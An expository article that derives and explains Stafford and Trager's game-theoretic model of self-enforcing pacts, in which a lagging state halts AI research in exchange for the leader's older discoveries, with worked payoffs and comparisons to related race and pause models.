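# Self-enforcing pacts that trade restraint in one technology for a share of others

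## The bargain, and what makes an agreement self-enforcing

In a technology race, rivals, usually states or firms, compete to be first to a powerful new capability. Where the research can go wrong and hurt everyone, both rivals may prefer a calmer race, but sovereign states have no government above them to enforce their promises. A sharing pact is one proposed solution. The laggard, the rival with less knowledge of the technology, stops its own research. The leader continues and gives the laggard one of its older discoveries for each new one it makes.

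Suppose the leader has made ten discoveries in some field and the laggard seven. Further discoveries are useful in their own right, and they eventually lead to a milestone technology that would give whoever reached it first a lasting advantage. Neither side knows how many more discoveries the milestone will take. When the leader makes its eleventh discovery, the laggard receives the eighth, and so on. The gap stays at three, so the leader reaches the milestone first.

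The laggard gives up its chance of winning. In return, its knowledge grows as fast, on average, as if it had kept researching, and it pays nothing for the research. The leader gives up sole use of its older discoveries, with whatever profit or military edge that brought, and becomes certain to reach the milestone first. Both gain from having one research programme instead of two. A new technology sometimes causes a failure, accident or other harm that hurts both sides, whichever one caused it, and the laggard now receives only technologies the leader has already tried out.

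Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain formally in *The IAEA Solution*. Their model is meant for artificial intelligence, and its milestone is "transformative AI", a breakthrough that fundamentally changes the strategic situation. They based it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps pass on knowledge of that technology.

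*The IAEA Solution* is a working draft from July 2022. Its first page is marked "Preliminary" and includes a request not to cite it without permission, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Stafford worked, posted it on its public website. No journal version seems to have followed. A profile of Trager from the Belgian institute CERIS includes publications as late as 2024 but still lists the paper as a 2022 work with no journal. Four months after the draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a separate model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* of when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. Some results in *The IAEA Solution* are proved and others come from computing cases numerically, so the direction of the effects is better established than the exact point at which each begins.

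### What holds a promise in place

A pact is self-enforcing when each side, at every point, does better by keeping it than by breaking it. A story by David Hume, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows why that is hard to arrange. One farmer's corn ripens today and his neighbour's ripens tomorrow, and each would gain from the other's help. But the farmer who receives help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose part of the harvest. A sharing pact has the same order of moves, because in each period the laggard must hold back from research before it learns whether the leader will share. If the two dealt only once, the leader would keep its discovery to itself, and the laggard, expecting this, would do its own research.

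Rivals who meet repeatedly have something to lose by breaking an agreement. We can see how much in a simple game where two states decide each year whether to hold back or race. The table gives one state's payoffs for the year, and the other state's are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each side a higher payoff whatever the rival does (5 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, 1 rather than 0 if it races). In a single year, then, both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

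Now let the game go on without end, and let each state follow a grim trigger: hold back as long as both have always held back, and after any breach race for ever. What this threat is worth depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is what a payoff one year later is worth today, as a fraction. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 every year for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. A state that cheats collects 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which comes to 5 + 9, or 14. Cheating is a bad deal. With δ at 0.4, holding back is worth only 5 and cheating about 5.7, and the promise breaks. The general condition is

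3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least one half. The 2 points that a cheat gains at once have to weigh less than the 2 points a year that it loses from next year on.

Two plans form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, as two grim triggers are here when δ is high enough. This test is too weak for a pact that rests on threats. A laggard might be so far behind that it would only lose money by racing, yet announce that it will race if the leader ever stops sharing. If the leader believes this and shares, the laggard never has to act on its threat, so each plan is a best reply to the other. But if the leader did stop, the laggard would do better to stay out. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the plans to remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including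 points that play never reaches if everyone behaves. The grim trigger meets this standard in the small game because, once a breach has happened and the rival is racing for good, a state gets 1 a year by racing and 0 by holding back alone, so carrying out the punishment is in its own interest.

It also matters that the states don't know which year will be the last. If both knew it was the tenth, neither would have a reason to hold back that year, because neither could lose anything afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back in the ninth year either, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* explains that this backward reasoning cannot start without a last period. A technology race ends when someone reaches the milestone, but Stafford and Trager assume that nobody knows when that will be, and that each new discovery at the front has the same chance of reaching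 it. In the small game, an uncertain end acts as a second discount. If each year had a one in ten chance of being the last, a state with a δ of 0.9 would weigh next year at 0.81, still well above one half.

### Knowledge that accumulates

In the small game the payoffs are the same every year, so a state that resisted the temptation to cheat last year faces the same temptation this year. A race is different because each side keeps what it learns. Fearon (2011) argued in *Arming and Arms Races* that a standard repeated game is a poor model of a weapons build-up, because arms add up from one period to the next. In Fearon's model, an attacker wins only if it has some multiple of the defender's arms. If it needs twice as many, one extra unit wins a war at one against none but achieves nothing at three against two. The effect of an extra unit therefore depends on what both sides have already built,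 and two equally armed states build until one more unit would not be decisive, then stop.

In the small game, if the leader's yearly payoff from an open race rises from 1 to 2 and then to 2.8 as it pulls ahead, and the other payoffs stay the same, the leader needs a higher discount factor to keep its word. The minimum is 2 divided by the difference between 5 and the race payoff, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.91. A leader with a δ of 0.9 therefore honours the deal in the first two positions and breaks it in the third. It is as patient as before, but it is now far enough ahead that the threat of a race no longer deters it.

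If the leader hands over one discovery for each new one it makes, its lead stays constant. A lead of three discoveries today will still be three next year, so a leader that found the pact worth keeping will find it so again. The rate of exchange therefore helps enforce the pact, whether or not it is fair.

Stafford and Trager argue that earlier models in which each side moves once and the race has a fixed end can't be used to study whether the threat of retaliation would keep a deal alive. Repeated games can, they say, but leave out the growing stock of knowledge. They note that Fearon's model includes this growth, but object that it is solved only for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each side's choice depends on where the two stand now, regardless of how they got there.

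A grim trigger cannot work under that restriction. Suppose the laggard breaks the pact and spends a year on research in full view of the leader, but finds nothing. The gap is still three, so rivals who look only at positions continue the pact as if the laggard had kept its word. A grim trigger requires them to race from then on, which they can do only if the leader remembers the breach. In the draft's model, rivals race if they do not condition on the past, although one may drop out after falling too far behind.

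Firms can sustain restraint even when their choices don't depend on each other's past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while a safety threshold advances at a steady speed. Whenever the more capable firm is beyond the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, slowing down together is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state. In one illustration, safety advances at half the top speed of development. Their formulas then give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 on a measure of risk that converts the rising danger of a race into an equivalent constant rate of disaster. Below 0.5, two firms level with the threshold cannot keep to a safe pace forever. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to a safe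 pace are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a grim trigger supports permanent pacing under the same condition as the strategies without memory, provided the risk stays under a ceiling. A firm that surges ahead in their game immediately puts itself in danger, which provides much of the deterrence that would otherwise have to come from punishment. This weakens the draft's contrast between the two approaches as a general statement about races. The result applies less easily to the sharing pact, where the leader has to hand over something of value. The leader risks no accident by withholding a discovery it has already made and tested, so the deterrent has to come from the laggard's response.

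### What the pact is not

The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe is a mutual pause or slowdown, in which a leader may have to stop while its rival catches up. Under a sharing pact, the leader never slows down or loses its lead, but it compensates the laggard, because only the laggard stops. Under a treaty of mutual restraint, the laggard might have to compensate the leader instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning the AI race might still sign such a treaty if it valued victory modestly enough and feared catastrophe enough. If it would not, the laggard could offer it something to join.

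The pact settles who reaches the milestone technology first and reduces the number of failures on the way, but the winner still gains all the power the technology gives. A ban would keep everyone from reaching it, and Stafford and Trager concede that for the most dangerous technologies a total ban on some research may be better for humanity. When states distrust each other, a ban tends to raise the question of who would police it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace that question from 1944 to 1951 and through the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The sharing pact is meant to work without such an authority.

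The rivals keep their projects separate, whereas in a merger they would pool their researchers and own the milestone together. The laggard has no part in the leader's current work and does not receive the leader's newest discoveries (three in the example).

Finally, the leader shares older discoveries one at a time instead of paying the laggard to leave the race. This gives the laggard a continuing reason to stay out and keeps it close enough to come back. If the leader paid one large sum, the laggard could take the money and keep racing, and no court could stop it. Paying in instalments removes that problem but can still fail because the gap between them keeps widening during the payments.

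Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates bargaining over terms from enforcing them, and shows that patience helps enforcement but can delay agreement. A government that gives the future great weight has more to lose from a breach, but it also expects to live with the terms for a long time, so it has reason to hold out for better ones. A sharing pact leaves much to bargain over, because research does not come in countable units. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader might release all its results up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule. The two sides would still have to agree on the date or schedule, and each will want a different one.

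The draft assumes one-for-one sharing and examines whether it would last. It lasts only if the laggard chooses to stay out of the race, though its own research might still reach the milestone first, and the leader chooses to keep sharing, though it is ahead and could keep everything. In the small game, one number was enough to determine whether both states would keep the agreement, because they were alike. Here the leader and the laggard have different incentives. As the gap widens, the laggard gives up less by staying out, and the leader has less to fear from a race.

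## A model of a race in which the leader can share

Stafford and Trager model the race as a game between two states to compare what each gains and gives up. Each state has a stock of discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. Both can see everything the other has done so far. The research can be done by the state itself or by private firms, as long as the state has better access to the firms' technology than its rival does, for example because of export controls.

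### One period of the game

At the start of each period, both states decide simultaneously whether to research. Researching lowers a state's payoff by 1, the unit for all other payoffs. A state that researches makes a discovery with probability ν and causes a failure with probability φ. A failure lowers each state's payoff by λ. Research can produce both a discovery and a failure in the same period, while a state that does not research produces neither.

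Both states then learn the results. A discovery that advances the frontier by one step is the milestone with probability θ. A laggard cannot reach the milestone by repeating a step the leader has already taken. Once either state reaches it, neither has any more moves. The winner gains τ in every later period and the other state loses κ. If both reach it in the same period, each has an even chance of winning. If neither does, the state with more knowledge chooses how much of its lead to share, from none to all of it, and the next period begins.

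Each discovery yields income in every period, including those after the race ends. It yields α to a state that alone holds it, or α/2 to each state if both hold it. If α is 0.9 and the leader has ten discoveries to the laggard's seven, the laggard earns 7 × 0.45, or 3.15 a period. The leader earns the same from those seven plus 0.9 from each of its other three, for a total of 5.85. If the leader makes its eleventh discovery and shares the eighth, each side's income rises by 0.45, to 6.3 for the leader and 3.6 for the laggard. If it doesn't share the eighth, it earns 6.75 and the laggard stays at 3.15.

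Sharing moves income from the leader to the laggard without changing the total, which is α times the number of discoveries at the frontier. The leader would lose the same 0.45 if the laggard made the eighth discovery itself. Research that only repeats the leader's discoveries therefore adds nothing to their combined income, but it costs the laggard 1 a period and exposes both to more failures. A pact avoids both that spending and the added risk.

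The draft illustrates the game with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff one period later is worth today | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is the milestone | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected cost to each state of failures from one state's research, per period | 0.25 |
| α | Income per period from a discovery held alone | 0.9 |
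| τ | Winner's gain in every period after the race | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost in every period after the race | 4 |

A leader researching alone would make a discovery every 2.5 periods on average and would need about ten discoveries, or 25 periods, to reach the milestone. The harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning.

### Two kinds of race, and the pact

Without a pact, the game can settle into a perpetual race, in which both states research until one reaches the milestone, or a limited race, in which a state that falls a certain number of discoveries behind quits permanently. If the return on research is low enough, neither state ever does any. Stafford and Trager find that the race is perpetual when α, the income from ordinary discoveries, is above some level, and limited when it is below that level.

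That level depends on the payoffs to a laggard so far behind that it has no real chance of winning. A discovery would still bring it α/2, or 0.45, in every later period. A payoff of 1 in every later period is worth δ/(1 − δ), or 19, today, so a 0.4 chance of earning 0.45 a period forever is worth 3.42. The research costs 1, plus 0.25 in expected harm to the laggard from its own failures. The laggard therefore gains by continuing, and the race is perpetual. If α were below about 0.33, the laggard would lose by researching and would quit.

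The alternative to both is the sharing pact, enforced by a grim trigger. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, the states switch permanently to whichever race would have occurred without a pact.

The leader does not share when it makes its last discovery. It learns that it has reached the milestone before it decides what to hand over, and by then the laggard can no longer punish it. Sharing would lower its payoff by α/2 a period and bring it nothing in return. Both sides foresee this from the start, so the deal allows for it, and the gap ends up one discovery wider than it began.

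### What the pact is worth to each side

The main text of the draft plots the incentives of the two states but gives no formula for the value of the pact. The algebra below derives one from the draft's stated payoffs, counting only payoffs beyond the income each side already has from existing discoveries.

Start with the laggard in a single period. It expects to lose λφ from the leader's failures. With probability ν the leader makes a discovery. If this isn't the milestone, the laggard receives an older discovery worth α/2 in every later period, and if it is, the laggard pays κ in every later period. Write m for δν/(1 − δ), which is the chance of a discovery multiplied by the present value of 1 a period for ever. The period is then worth

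−λφ + m((1 − θ)α/2 − θκ).

With probability 1 − νθ the race is still on afterwards. The next period then looks exactly like this one, because the gap has not changed. So the value of the pact equals this period's worth plus δ(1 − νθ) times the value of the pact again. With D = 1 − δ(1 − νθ), solving for the value gives

Laggard: [−λφ + m((1 − θ)α/2 − θκ)] / D

Leader: [−1 − λφ + m((1 − θ)α/2 + θ(α + τ))] / D

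The leader's formula differs in that the leader pays for the research. The leader gains α from an ordinary discovery but gives up α/2 of that by sharing an older one. It keeps the full α from the last discovery and also gains τ.

With the draft's values, m is 7.6 and D is 0.088. The laggard has a nine in ten chance of gaining 0.45 and a one in ten chance of losing 4, so its expected gain (0.405) almost exactly balances its expected loss (0.4), and the failures make the total negative. The pact is worth about −2.41 to the laggard and 37.18 to the leader.

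The laggard may accept a pact with a negative value because its alternatives can be worse. A value of zero represents a world in which nobody makes another discovery, and the laggard can't bring that about. Researching alone and sharing nothing would be worth 72.16 to the leader, so the leader will continue whatever the laggard does. If the laggard sat out and received nothing, it would suffer from the leader's failures and eventually be defeated, an outcome worth −37.39 to it. The shared discoveries are worth 34.98 to the laggard and take the same amount from the leader, so the pact is worth −2.41 to the laggard. The laggard could also race, and it accepts the pact only if racing would be worth even less.

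It matters little that the laggard's value is negative. It would not be negative if the loser lost 3.7 a period instead of 4, and it would rise to about 1.48 if the leader also shared its last discovery.

Neither formula includes the gap between the two sides. New discoveries under the pact are worth as much to a laggard one step behind as to one ten steps behind, so the gap can affect cooperation only by changing what each side would get from a race. The formulas also give the value at the start of a period, but the leader is tempted to break the pact at the end of one, when it already has a discovery. Handing over an older discovery at that point lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a present value of 8.55, and in exchange it gets only the continuation of the pact.

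### A single ladder with a hidden top

In a footnote, Stafford and Trager explain that the stock of discoveries represents a single domain, in which each discovery builds directly on the one before. A single number can therefore describe how far apart the rivals are. A laggard with seven discoveries must make the eighth before the ninth and cannot skip to the eleventh. Because the order is fixed, everything the leader shares is also a step toward the milestone the laggard has given up.

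Many races offer more than one route. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one, as vaccine makers could use viral vectors or work towards mRNA. If the new method finishes twice as fast on average, a firm that keeps to the old one still wins a third of the time, so counting its discoveries understates the threat it poses. Firms also have a reason to hide their progress, because a rival that learns it is behind can change its research plan and bargain harder over a licence. They conceal breakthroughs when the reward for winning is extremely high and the law strongly protects firms that made a discovery but did not patent it. In the basic sharing game, both sides already know each other's position, so sharing a discovery does not reveal how far ahead the leader is.

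In this model, the laggard also receives only what the leader chooses to share. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models AI rivals whose gap closes by itself, by a fixed fraction each month, as knowledge spreads from the leader. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower starts six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from this diffusion. If four in five of the discoveries promised under the pact would similarly have reached the laggard anyway, the leader's sharing would be worth about 7 to the laggard instead of 35, and the leader would have little to withhold as a punishment.

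The players don't know where the top of the ladder is, and each new step has the same chance θ of reaching it. Every period of the pact therefore looks like any other, so a short formula can give its value. There is also no known last round from which cooperation could unravel.

Long before the draft, economists had studied leaders who sell results to laggards. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, considered licensing in a two-stage patent race. Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, asked how firms' willingness to license changes as they approach a finish that both can see. Stafford and Trager add shared failures and assume there is no court.

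Erkal and Minehart's simplest case has two research steps, after which a firm can sell its product. The two firms share whenever that raises their joint profit, because the laggard can pay the leader a fee. Suppose a firm alone in the market earns 10, two competing firms earn 4 each, and research costs 1. When the leader has finished and the laggard has one step to go, the firms together get 8 if they share the step and 10 − 1 = 9 if they don't, so they don't share. When the leader has taken one step and the laggard none, the lead is still one step, but the laggard might finish first, and sharing would bring its profits forward. If each firm completes steps at a rate of 0.5 and discounts the future at 0.2, Erkal and Minehart's condition for sharing puts a weight of 0.34 on a gain of 11 and 0.66 on a loss of 1. The weighted gain is larger, so the firms share.

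If competition is mild enough that the laggard never gives up, sharing that stops as the finish approaches does not resume. If competition is so fierce that a laggard quits once it falls behind, sharing can instead be weakest at the start. A race for a decisive technology may well resemble the second case, so a visible finish does not necessarily make sharing harder as the rivals approach it. Sharing can break down in the model even though courts enforce every licence, and states would have to share without that enforcement.

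When the finish line is known, the laggard can also lose its leverage. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the eventual winner of such a race often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. A leader in that position has no reason to offer a share in exchange for a rival's restraint. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they made progress uncertain and found that the leader worked harder than the follower, and that both worked harder as the gap narrowed.

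The states in Stafford and Trager's model cannot respond in that way, because each either researches at a fixed rate or doesn't research, so the pact never lets the leader slow down. It slows progress at the frontier only by preventing races in which the laggard would have caught up. When two rivals start a period level, at least one of them makes a discovery 64 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for a leader working alone. If effort could vary, a leader with no rival close behind might slow down and take more care, but the model leaves out this benefit.

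### Safe transfers, two states and no attacks

In the model, shared knowledge carries no risk of failure because the leader has already tested it. But elsewhere in the draft, Stafford and Trager say that failures can also come from how a state uses or regulates a technology, and a tested design does not prevent those.

A period of research gives each side an expected loss of 0.25 from failures and yields 0.4 discoveries, or a loss of 0.625 per discovery. If every transferred discovery carried that same risk, the pact would, by a rough estimate, be worth 2.6 less to each side, or 34.6 to the leader and −5.0 to the laggard. Nearly all the saving from fewer failures would be gone, but the laggard would still save on research, which for these values is the larger part of what the pact saves.

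In the companion model by Stafford and colleagues, states choose between a more capable version of a technology and a safer one. A safety improvement makes any given version less dangerous, but it may also lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version than it otherwise would have. When rivals are only mildly hostile, a larger improvement is needed to reduce the total risk. Safety knowledge shared under a pact could also lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version, but the sharing game leaves this out because states in it never choose how much risk to take in using what they know.

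With only two states, the laggard's restraint guarantees that the leader wins. A third state outside the pact would remove that guarantee and continue to cause failures. The leader can share the same discovery with many laggards at once, but it needs restraint from each of them. Each state also cares less about the harm it causes when it has more rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models N racing laboratories, each of which takes account of only its own 1/N share of the common hazard, so each ignores half the danger it creates when there are two laboratories and nine tenths when there are ten.

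Having many firms in a race does not necessarily prevent cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but can't restart. Beyond a certain level of danger, a firm left racing alone would rather stop. If firms can see each other's decisions, one that stops can therefore count on its rival to follow, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to any number of firms. It does not carry over to the sharing pact, because the leader is supposed to continue and an outsider may have strong reasons to continue too.

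Finally, neither state in the model can attack or sabotage the other, although the pact requires the laggard to stand by while its rival approaches a lasting advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the danger of such a situation, in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI and the other must choose whether to start a preventive conflict before that happens. The first state must show convincingly that it would not abuse its power.

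In the draft's illustration, a laggard that received nothing and sat out would give up as much as 37.39 for an attack that permanently ended all research. Under the pact it would give up no more than 2.41, because the attack would also end the flow of shared discoveries. Sharing removes most of the motive for that kind of attack, but it does much less to discourage one that halts only the leader and leaves the laggard free to go on and win.

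Threats of sabotage might also help sustain a pact. Fudenberg and Koh point to proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to disable or destroy a rival's data centres. A laggard too far behind to worry the leader by racing could use such a threat to make the leader keep sharing its discoveries. But a leader able to disable the laggard's laboratories could keep it out of the race without sharing anything.

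## How far apart the rivals must be

In the draft's example, the pact is worth 37.18 to the leader and −2.41 to the laggard however large the gap between them, so whether each side keeps it depends on what a race from that gap would be worth to it.

The laggard decides at the start of each period whether to research. If it is G discoveries behind, it keeps the pact when

laggard's value of the pact ≥ laggard's value of a race from gap G.

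The leader decides after it has made a discovery. If it then hands over nothing, it starts the race G + 1 ahead. It therefore keeps the pact when

leader's value of the pact ≥ α/(2(1 − δ)) + leader's value of a race from gap G + 1.

The term α/(2(1 − δ)) is the worth of the withheld discovery, which is 0.45 in every period from the next one on, or 9 in total. (The same income is worth 8.55 one period earlier, when the leader makes its choice, but this condition values everything at the start of the next period.)

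### What a race is worth

In any period of a perpetual race there is a 0.24 chance that only the leader makes a discovery, which widens the gap by one, and a 0.24 chance that only the laggard does, which narrows it by one. Otherwise both make a discovery (0.16) or neither does (0.36), and the gap stays the same. If V(g) is the value of the race to one side at gap g, then for any gap of at least one

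V(g) = c + δ[ν(1 − ν)(1 − θ)V(g + 1) + ν(1 − ν)V(g − 1) + (ν²(1 − θ) + (1 − ν)²)V(g)].

The factor 1 − θ appears wherever the leader makes a discovery, because the race continues only if that discovery is not the milestone. The constant c is the value of one period of racing in itself. Each side spends 1 on research and expects to lose 0.5 from failures, half of it from its rival's work. The chance of a discovery that yields 1 a period forever is worth 7.6 today. The leader gains 7.6 × 0.9 from its own discoveries, loses 7.6 × 0.45 when the laggard duplicates older ones, and gains 0.76 from the chance of winning. Subtracting the 1.5 for research and failures gives the leader a c of 2.68. The laggard gains 3.42 from discoveries and loses 3.04 from the chance that the leader wins, so the same subtraction gives it a c of −1.12.

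If the laggard were too far behind ever to catch up, every period would look the same, and the race would be worth c/0.088 to each side. That is 30.45 for the leader and −12.73 for the laggard. At smaller gaps the laggard might draw level, and the value of that possibility shrinks by a constant factor r with each extra step. Putting r^g into the recursion gives

0.2052r² − 0.5212r + 0.228 = 0,

and the root below one is about 0.562. The number r^g is the laggard's chance of drawing level before the race ends, discounted for the time it would take. From two steps behind it is about 0.32.

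The last thing needed is the value of a tie, which is the same for both sides. A period that starts level is worth 2.148 in itself. After it, each side has a 0.216 chance of being one step ahead in a continuing race and the same chance of being one step behind, and there is a 0.504 chance that they are still level. Solving for the tie gives 12.87. The two values of a race are then

Leader ahead by g: 30.45 − 17.58r^g

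Laggard behind by g: −12.73 + 25.60r^g

### Only a gap of two works

We can now put these values into the two conditions. In the table, the leader's payoff from breaking the pact includes the 9 it gets from the withheld discovery.

| Gap | Laggard keeps pact | Laggard races | Leader keeps pact | Leader withholds, then races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.41 | 1.65 | 37.18 | 33.9 | Laggard breaks it |
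| 2 | −2.41 | −4.65 | 37.18 | 36.3 | Both keep it |
| 3 | −2.41 | −8.19 | 37.18 | 37.7 | Leader breaks it |

The pact holds only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager plot the same case and reach the same answer, which they call the Goldilocks effect because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

The pact fails for different reasons on the two sides of the window. At a gap of one, the laggard does better in a race than under the pact, so it would not sign. At a gap of three, both rivals would do better under the pact than in a race. The leader would get 37.18 instead of 27.3, and the laggard −2.41 instead of −8.19. But each time the leader makes a discovery, it can keep 9 for itself before the race begins, and when it is three steps ahead, that gain is enough to make it break the pact.

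The two sides together gain from a pact at any of these gaps. Their combined payoff is 34.8 under a pact, compared with 22.2 in a race from a gap of one and 19.1 from a gap of three. A large joint gain therefore doesn't guarantee that a pact will enforce itself.

### Why higher stakes can help

Reducing what depends on winning can make a pact impossible. When Stafford and Trager lower κ, the harm the loser suffers in every period after the race, from 4 to 1 and leave everything else the same, no gap between the rivals sustains a pact. The laggard now accepts even at a gap of one, because the pact is worth 23.5 to it and a race only 21.0. But the leader refuses. Withholding a discovery and racing is worth 38.4 to it from a gap of one, against 37.18 for the pact, and it gains still more by breaking the pact at wider gaps.

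The pact is worth the same to the leader at any κ, because the leader never loses under it. It could lose a race, though, and a higher κ makes losing worse. A leader that breaks the pact at a gap of two starts the race three ahead. That position is worth 29.9 to it when κ is 1 but only 27.3 when κ is 4, and the drop is enough to keep the leader sharing.

A higher κ also gives a close laggard more reason to race. A laggard one step behind has a good chance of escaping the loss by racing, whereas one far behind expects to lose with or without a pact, so κ lowers the value of both its options by almost the same amount. A higher κ therefore raises both the smallest gap at which the laggard will accept a pact and the largest gap at which the leader will share. Solving the same equations for other values of κ shows this shift towards larger gaps.

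| Loser's cost per period (κ) | Gaps at which both keep the pact |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | None |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 and 4 |
| 20 | 4 and 5 |

The window widens a little as it moves, but in this example it never covers more than two gaps, however high κ goes. High stakes make a pact easier for rivals who are already a suitable distance apart, but harder for rivals who are nearly level.

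The row for κ = 2 shows that a gap of one is sometimes enough. Stafford and Trager note such cases when the stakes are in a middle range, but suspect the cases arise only because the model counts discoveries in whole numbers. If knowledge were continuous, they say, there might always be some range of very small gaps where the laggard would refuse.

Models of a mutual pause give the opposite result on stakes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant task. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. In this model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

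In their model, a gap can also make the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With the winner taking everything and little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, their formulas imply that two equal states will each match the other's pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At a gap of 0.1 on their scale, this threshold falls to 0.4 for the frontrunner and rises to 2.8 for the laggard. The frontrunner gives up little by pausing, since it will probably still win, while the laggard gives up its best chance of overtaking and gets nothing in return. Roussel and colleagues therefore find a range of conditions in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

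Under a sharing pact, the leader gives the laggard a share of other technologies in return for its restraint. A wider gap between them therefore makes the laggard easier to satisfy and the leader harder. The exchange also explains why the stakes affect a pact differently from a pause. In a pause, a bigger prize gives both states a reason to race, whereas under a pact the leader already has the prize, so a bigger one gives it more to protect.

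### A laggard with no hope of catching up

As the gap grows, the terms in r^g disappear, and each side's choice comes down to a simple comparison.

A laggard with no chance of winning still gains from research if the income from repeating the leader's discoveries exceeds the cost. It races on when

δνα/(2(1 − δ)) > 1 + λφ.

This is the condition for a perpetual race, and in the example it holds as long as α is above about 0.33.

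For the leader, the algebra takes one more step. Subtracting its value of a race against a hopeless laggard from its value of the pact leaves

[λφ + δνθα/(2(1 − δ))] / D, where D = 1 − δ + δνθ.

The leader shares if this is at least α/(2(1 − δ)), the worth of the withheld discovery. Multiplying both sides by D and cancelling leaves

λφ ≥ α/2.

The pace of research, the value of winning and the discount factor all cancel out of the condition. By breaking the pact, the leader gets one more discovery that it alone holds, worth α/2 a period more to it than a shared one, but the laggard's failures then cost it λφ a period for as long as the race lasts. The extra discovery is also an advantage only until the race ends, because a leader that keeps the pact doesn't share its last discovery and so ends up with one more exclusive discovery too. Otherwise the leader's average income is the same whether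 it keeps or breaks the pact, because a distant laggard duplicates its discoveries about as fast as the pact would have transferred them.

In the draft's example, the extra discovery is worth 0.45 a period and the expected harm from the laggard's failures is 0.25, so the leader won't share with a hopeless laggard. It would share if the expected harm rose to 0.45 or if α fell to 0.5.

Together, the two limits divide the cases. With failures costing 0.25 a period:

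- If α is below 0.33, a distant laggard drops out and the leader shares nothing.
- If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would race, and the leader shares to prevent its accidents.
- If α is above 0.5, a distant laggard would race and the leader lets it.

The middle case requires dangerous research. If the loss from failure is less than about 0.15 a period, the case disappears, because any α high enough to keep the laggard racing is also high enough to stop the leader sharing. Discoveries must also come fast enough, as Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote. By the formulas above, ν must exceed (1 − δ)/δ (about 0.05 when δ is 0.95), however large the loss from failure.

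*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, showed that a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can deter its rivals entirely, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog into the lead. The Stafford and Trager model allows for lucky streaks, so a small lead does not settle the race. Even a laggard that is very far behind won't stop if its research pays for itself along the way.

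Gallini and Winter (1985) found in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* that when two firms can license their production methods to each other, licensing discourages research if their costs start far apart and encourages it if they start close. But a firm that is far behind can pay for a licence that a court will enforce, whereas only the prospect of a race makes the leader keep to a sharing pact.

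### What is proved and what is computed

Stafford and Trager state the general results as two propositions. Proposition 1, which they prove, describes what they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If α is at or below a threshold α*, a large enough gap always makes possible an equilibrium in which the laggard never researches. If α is above α*, no gap is large enough to guarantee such an equilibrium. The laggard may stay out because the leader shares with it or because it has given up. In the example, α* is 0.5, the larger of the two limits above.

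Proposition 2, on the Goldilocks effect, rests partly on Proposition 1 and partly on numerical computation. It gives four conditions under which the pact holds over some range of gaps and a perpetual race follows at any gap outside that range: discoveries come fast enough, α lies in a middle range starting no lower than α*, each discovery has a low enough chance of being the milestone, and the stakes τ + κ are high enough. These conditions are sufficient, so a pact might also work without them. The algebra for the example helps explain why each condition is there.

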